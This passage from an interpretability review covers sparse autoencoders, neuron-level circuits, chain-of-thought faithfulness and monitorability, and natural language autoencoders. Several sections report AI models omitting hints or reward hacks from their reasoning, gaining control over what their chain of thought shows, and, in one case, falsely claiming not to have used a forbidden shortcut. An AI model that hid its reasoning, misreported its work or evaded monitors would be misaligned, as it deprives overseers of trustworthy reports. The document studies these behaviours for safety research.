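The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

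In the three-feature example, an SAE with zero offsets and exactly the directions A, B and C in its dictionary would reconstruct any single feature perfectly. When A and B are active together, it would produce the code (½, ½, 0), which reconstructs a vector with the right direction but half the right length. So even an SAE with the correct dictionary can make errors when features are active together.

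To name a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and propose a description, or have a language model do this. They can then test the description by strengthening the feature inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

As the dictionary grows, a broad feature may split into many narrow ones, so the number of concepts found depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. A narrow feature may also absorb part of a broad one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. A reader who trusted the label "begins with S" would then be wrong about when the feature is active.

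SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction, which omits this part, usually made the model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs at many layers, which could make the drop in performance worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting the drop into computing power is hard to do well.

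A feature can seem plausible without reflecting anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper cites studies in which SAEs, and even some causal methods, produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Because these networks were untrained, any concept a researcher finds in them must come from the data or the method.

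### Finding the parts that cause a behaviour

An SAE shows what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

The basic technique is activation patching. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". The procedure is as follows:

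1. Run the model on "The parents" and record how far the score of "are" exceeds that of "is".
2. Run it on "The parent" and save the activations.
3. Run it on "The parents" again, but replace the activation of one component with the saved value.
4. See how much the difference between the two scores changes.

If the difference is 4 for the first input and −4 for the second, and patching one neuron lowers it from 4 to 2, that neuron accounts for a quarter of the gap of 8. Mean ablation instead replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs, which removes the information the component carries about the particular sentence.

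Patching every component separately is slow because each patch requires a new run of the model, and a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, for example by applying integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels, and then test the highest-scoring components together.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe two standard tests of a circuit. Let m be the difference in scores, averaged over many sentences. Faithfulness is

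(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. The second test puts the average in place of the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. Here an ideal circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it produces the behaviour. Confusingly, researchers call this second measure "completeness", although a low score is better and the word means something else for integrated gradients.

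### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder differs from an SAE in what it has to reproduce. An SAE receives an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP and has to produce the MLP's output, again through a short list of internal features. For a feature i, the transcoder computes

aᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + cᵢ)

and the output is b + Σ aᵢuᵢ, where eᵢ is the direction that the feature reads from the input, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and cᵢ and b are offsets. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, and a researcher can follow which features contribute to which later features.

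Anthropic's researchers used this idea in 2025 to build attribution graphs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts of the model at the values they had on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is then the product of an activation and a weight. The graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs, and arrows for the contributions between them. Software removes the weakest nodes and arrows, and researchers group related features by hand.

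One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude combined two facts to answer, rather than recalling a memorised "Austin". Features for Dallas first activated features for Texas, and these joined with features for the concept of a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features inside the model, the output changed to "Sacramento". This experiment is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it changed the original model and the result could have contradicted the graph.

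Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was selling at the time, using a dictionary of 30 million internal features. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are drawn from these successes.

Even a successful graph leaves out a good deal of the model's computation. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and people can't interpret them. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Anthropic has described the captured part only as a fraction of the total computation, so it is hard to say how much is missing. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to explain the attention patterns in GPT-2, a much older model, using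 separate transcoders for the two signals that determine which words attend to which.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them.

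Researchers compared the sparse models with ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

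In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same tests found far fewer such weights in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

This applies the inherently interpretable approach that Rudin favoured to a network's connections. It avoids the reconstruction errors of SAEs because the circuit is part of the model itself. But the models are small and have limited abilities, and understanding one does not explain a large model already deployed. Gao and colleagues therefore trained "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model. A researcher could then study a behaviour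 in the sparse model and check whether a matching change affects the dense one.

### The return to neurons

SAEs, transcoders and sparse training are all based on the belief that one cannot understand an ordinary model's neurons directly. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford University, challenged that belief with experiments on subject-verb agreement.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough to match the SAEs, with almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. When they repeated Anthropic's experiment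 with cities and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, they found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state. The result removed one of the main practical reasons for training an SAE first, although these tasks are simple and a small circuit may still contain neurons that nobody can describe.

The idea reached a much wider audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata and Olah, had misread the evidence that first convinced them of superposition. Their best-known example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recombined the pieces, but Cammarata now reports that none do. The cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation, a V shape that cats' faces and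 the fronts of cars share.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should have mixed unrelated concepts instead. This is strong evidence about one family of image classifiers, but less direct for language models.

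Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata separates the two because strongly positive and strongly negative values can mean different things. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then.

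The 90% figure depends heavily on definitions, as the essay acknowledges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Researchers could count this as one job or several, depending on how broadly they define a job. Cammarata attributes most such cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

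#### Goodfire's technical tests

A companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the argument more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide each MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested sparsity by setting the weakest 92.2% of each token's neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, a description of what a neuron does when it is strongly active covers most of its effect on the model.

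Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Other tests showed how much one could predict from the description alone:

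- A judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model estimated the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it was strongly active. These estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- A model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Telling a neuron's passages from random text is a fairly easy test. A judge who knows only that the neuron concerns Colorado will rarely confuse the two, and passages about Utah or Denver's sports teams would be a harder comparison. Simulating the neuron is more demanding because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and the simulated responses go back into the model.

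The sparsity figure also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. When the shared expert's neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together keeps 12% for the same rise in loss.

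inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9%. In each family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No person could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, however clear each description was. A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as the 200 for subject-verb agreement suggest, so these numbers limit the hope of understanding everything at once more than the hope of answering specific questions.

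#### What each neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

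Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with a lens, a tool that translates activations into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up, scaled down or reversed, so one that served two unrelated concepts with the same sign would tend to add both whenever it was active. The low figure is therefore good evidence against superposition in what neurons add, provided that the lens can detect the concepts. The lens could miss a concept that has no obvious word.

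Researchers found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, and most of the tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. These uses required no extra training, which is the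 main practical advantage of neurons over SAEs.

### Objections and what would settle them

Many researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, includes three reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

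Potts's objection was fair in October, when the claims about language models rested mainly on preliminary audits, but the November studies have since given the hunch considerable support. Hilton's objection is harder to answer because it concerns a different quantity. Researchers could know the main function of 90% of neurons and still not know how those neurons together produce a proof or determine whether a model deceives someone. Cammarata has conceded that the essay offers no full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

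Some older evidence also suggests that combinations of neurons matter. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the 2012 image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components explained the network more completely and were easier for people to understand. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, has an outdated architecture, so the same comparison on a modern language model would be more informative.

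The two sides may also each be partly right, but about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry the results of every earlier layer in a limited number of dimensions, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. If the neurons were in superposition as well, the interference would probably create too much noise. On this view, SAEs could still be useful for reading the residual stream even if the neurons don't need to be decomposed.

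A labelling experiment could settle whether most neurons have one main function. Researchers would draw neurons at random from several models, decide in advance what counts as one function and the weakest activation to include, and have raters judge the neurons without knowing where they came from. The sample should also include random directions and neurons from untrained networks, the kind of control that Méloux and colleagues want. If raters found a single function for most of these controls too, the 90% figure would reflect the raters' judgment more than the model's structure. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim but has not yet published the results.

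Testing Hilton's objection requires replacing many neurons at once. Goodfire measured the damage from simulating one neuron at a time, but small errors could add up when thousands of simulated neurons feed into each other. Researchers could replace a growing share of a model's neurons with activations predicted from their descriptions. They could then measure the remaining performance as Bushnaq did for SAEs, by the computing power needed to train an equally good model. If performance held up, the descriptions would contain most of what the neurons do. A collapse would mean that much of the computation lies in weak activations, or in details and combinations that short descriptions of single neurons leave out.

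## Written reasoning and activations translated into words

A language model can also be explained in ordinary language. The model may write a chain of thought, or researchers may train a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. The reviews of 2017 to 2020 hardly covered written explanations of complex models.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

A chain of thought looks like a good explanation because the model writes it before answering and then uses it as input. But the model can also use information that it never writes down. Researchers test for this by planting a piece of information and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

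1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and names a random option other than the model's first choice.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
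4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30 cases, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

The best-known results are from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026) set out to extend in *Lie to Me*. They tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not omitting it to save space. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

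Young ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people.

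The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger than that, but small differences between models, or between the 2025 and 2026 studies, mean little. In a keyword-based count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

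*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model that reads the professor's opinion may look harder for arguments in favour of that option, write them down and then rely on them. Its chain of thought would be incomplete, but the model would have used every step in it. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching for particular words can underestimate or overestimate faithfulness. This objection weakens the claim that 25% measures how often the reasoning is faithful. However, a chain of thought that omits the hint still doesn't tell readers why the answer changed, because in these experiments the hint caused the change.

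An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a monitor needs only text that tends to show signs of dangerous behaviour when it occurs, not a perfect account of the computation.

### Reasoning that newer models leave unwritten

A model has to write down its reasoning only when it cannot do the work internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore measured how capable models are without a chain of thought. It also measured how well they can control what their chain of thought contains, since a model with good control could leave out incriminating steps.

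As developers improve their models, the models tend to get better both at reasoning without writing and at controlling their chain of thought. Models that predict ordinary text more accurately (those with lower perplexity) reason better without writing, and some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can increase control over the chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

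*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 safety researchers said OpenAI's new Astra model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs some of its layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. The same post notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer even as they become less readable.

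Developers can make written reasoning less informative by scoring it during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a small experiment in the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of training, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

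Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. The method needs no human labels and no monitor during training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It is not yet known whether the method would offset the effect of lower perplexity in the largest models.

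Some of Anthropic's evidence that models reason without writing it down comes from their activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a line saying that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but a translation of its activations into words described an attempt to mislead a grader.

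### From the logit lens to the J-space

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. To predict the next token, a language model compares the final state of the residual stream with a direction for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, because the model may represent the same concept along different directions at different depths.

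Anthropic researchers proposed a correction in 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation h at one token changes the final state of the residual stream, both there and at later tokens. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

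The lens multiplies an activation by J before comparing it with the vocabulary. In a toy example where each activation has two numbers, the final layer reads "spider" from the first number, while a middle layer stores that concept in the second. The logit lens gives the middle-layer activation (0, 1) a "spider" score of 0. If the later layers usually move the second number into the first place, J turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the score becomes 1.

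Averaging over many texts is meant to find concepts the model could talk about if the occasion arose, not only words it is about to produce. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The output contained only the copied sentence.

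The researchers also changed the activations to test whether these words affected the model's behaviour. They asked Claude to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens just before it answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

They gave the name J-space to the part of an activation that one can build from a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To see whether this small part matters, they split the representation of each concept in two and repeated the swapping experiment with each part:

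| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variation | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space part | 6 to 7% | 59% |
| The rest | about 93% | 5% |
| The J-lens directions themselves | not applicable | 88% |

The first of these results follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. The contrast with the remaining 93% is more informative, since that part also represents the concept but hardly influences what the model reports. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, language models probably have some working memory for intermediate results, because each layer passes its results on through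 the residual stream, but this memory may lack some of the properties claimed for the J-space.

The lens produces noise in roughly the first third of the model. Its basic version also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss concepts that need a phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this approach by scoring candidate phrases against an activation. The result is still a ranked list, and the reader has to work out how "nine", "seven" and "answer" are related.

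### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method on 7 May 2026. It uses two language models, both adapted from the target model that the researchers want to understand:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record the activation h for one token at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model in most experiments. They scale it to length 1.
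2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. One position in the prompt holds the activation in place of a word, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, contains only the target's layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description, without the original text or activation, and produces an estimate ĥ.
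4. The software computes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and updates both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward.

To update the verbaliser, the software can sample several descriptions of the same activation. If one leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

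The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

Without further training, copies of the target model produced nonsense, because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and described what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable.

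The warm start trained the autoencoder to express guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made about another model's processing from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What the evaluations showed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five kinds of test to check whether someone could use the descriptions to recover known information, such as properties of the text or what the model would do next. Performance improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

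The Opus autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so a higher FVE does not guarantee more useful descriptions when comparing different models. The tests also could not show that autoencoders are uniquely useful, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

A stricter test is to change a description and observe the effect on the target model. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that description and altered related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the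 new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

In a second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for a random odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number. Editing the description from "reward" to "penalty" and applying the difference in the same way made Opus choose odd numbers more often. Because the edit did not specify which number to choose, they took this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. They warn that Opus's behaviour on this prompt is brittle and that the experiment did not seem to work through the public version of the model.

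Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this internal state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. It could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer, and the same edit would change any of these. Their reading seems right, since the experiment supports the rough content of the description but not the psychological terms in it.

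### Private codes and invented detail

Training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor recover the activation. In principle, the verbaliser could write "a story about Napoleon" whenever the activation represented a dog, and the reconstructor could learn to turn those words back into the dog activation. The reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was false. Šekrst and Geld therefore argue that reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes it truthfully.

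The text could also hide a code in its wording or punctuation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, which suggests that this can happen. To look for codes in the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes should have destroyed information held in the exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training.

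Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions, or cutting them to two or three sentences, reduced the FVE much more. Both changes also remove ordinary information, so the larger reductions are little evidence about codes. The paraphrasing test would also not detect the Napoleon problem, because a false statement is still false after translation into French. The evidence is good against codes that depend on wording, but not against a consistent use of false statements.

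The researchers could check the descriptions' claims about the text that the target model had read, and a substantial share of these claims were false throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, a description might correctly say that a passage concerned Korean historical records but name a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The writing quality of the descriptions declined during training.

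Deleting true claims from a description generally increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these checks also concern claims about the text. Nobody can look up what a model was thinking, so the reliability of claims about its thoughts is unknown. Those claims matter most to auditors who use autoencoders to look for hidden motives.

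#### Independent tests on open models

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A reader who saw only the autoencoders' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions.

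One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser produced three names in a single description: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two of the surnames share letters and sounds with "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld feared, since the false names may carry real information.

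The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. A language model checked the claims against the text alone, so it may have marked a correct claim about what the target model predicted would come next as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders and found that unsupported content and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. These results differ less than they appear to, because unsupported content rose by at most 11 percentage points in the new runs, from an already high level. Most of it therefore seems to have been present after the warm start.

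Lek and colleagues show another weakness of the reward with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four did, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as (1, 0), so it earns a reward.

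| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard method | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims with little loss of classification accuracy, although predictions of the target model's behaviour became slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward also does not require claims to be true, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

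### Other trained decoders

Autoencoders belong to a group of methods that train a language model to read activations. Two others, LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) and activation oracles (Karvonen and colleagues), answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on activations paired with known correct answers. This trains the decoder directly for correctness, unlike an autoencoder's training, but only on the kinds of question that researchers can label.

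An oracle's answer can also be a guess prompted by the question. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer that isn't based on anything in the activation. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian is better evidence, because no question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

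The same experiments tested whether autoencoder training prepares a model well to answer questions. It helped compared with no preparation, but more reinforcement learning did not always improve the results. Training a model to reproduce the words just before an activation often worked as well, and it was simpler and took less compute.

In March 2026, Chalnev independently developed cycle-consistent activation oracles, which also use a verbaliser, a reconstructor and reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues cite a study of this kind of training in which Zhang and Turner initialised autoencoders in different ways and obtained similar reconstruction accuracy but descriptions of differing plausibility. Readers therefore cannot use the reconstruction score to decide which description to believe.

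Unlike sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders need no separate step to label internal features, but they are opaque themselves. A researcher cannot tell which part of an activation produced a sentence, or whether the verbaliser added an inference. They also require a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a person has to choose which parts to translate. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those with other methods.

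## What can be proved about explanations

Researchers can sometimes prove that an explanation method has a certain property, or that no method of its kind can have it. Most of these proofs concern feature attribution, circuits or sparse autoencoders, and many are negative.

### What the Shapley axioms leave open

Shapley's rule is the only way to divide a game's winnings that satisfies four axioms:

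- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total winnings.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share of two games combined is the sum of the player's shares in each.

The lender's model from earlier shows why the axioms allow only one answer. A missed payment alone raised the estimated chance of default by 0.3, high debts alone raised it by 0.1, and both together raised it by 0.6. Additivity lets us score this game as the sum of three simpler ones: one worth 0.3 that needs only the missed payment, one worth 0.1 that needs only the debts, and one worth 0.2 that needs both. The dummy and efficiency axioms give the 0.3 to the missed payment and the 0.1 to the debts, and symmetry splits the 0.2 equally, so the missed payment must score 0.4 and the debts 0.2. Every game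 can be split this way, although some pieces may be negative.

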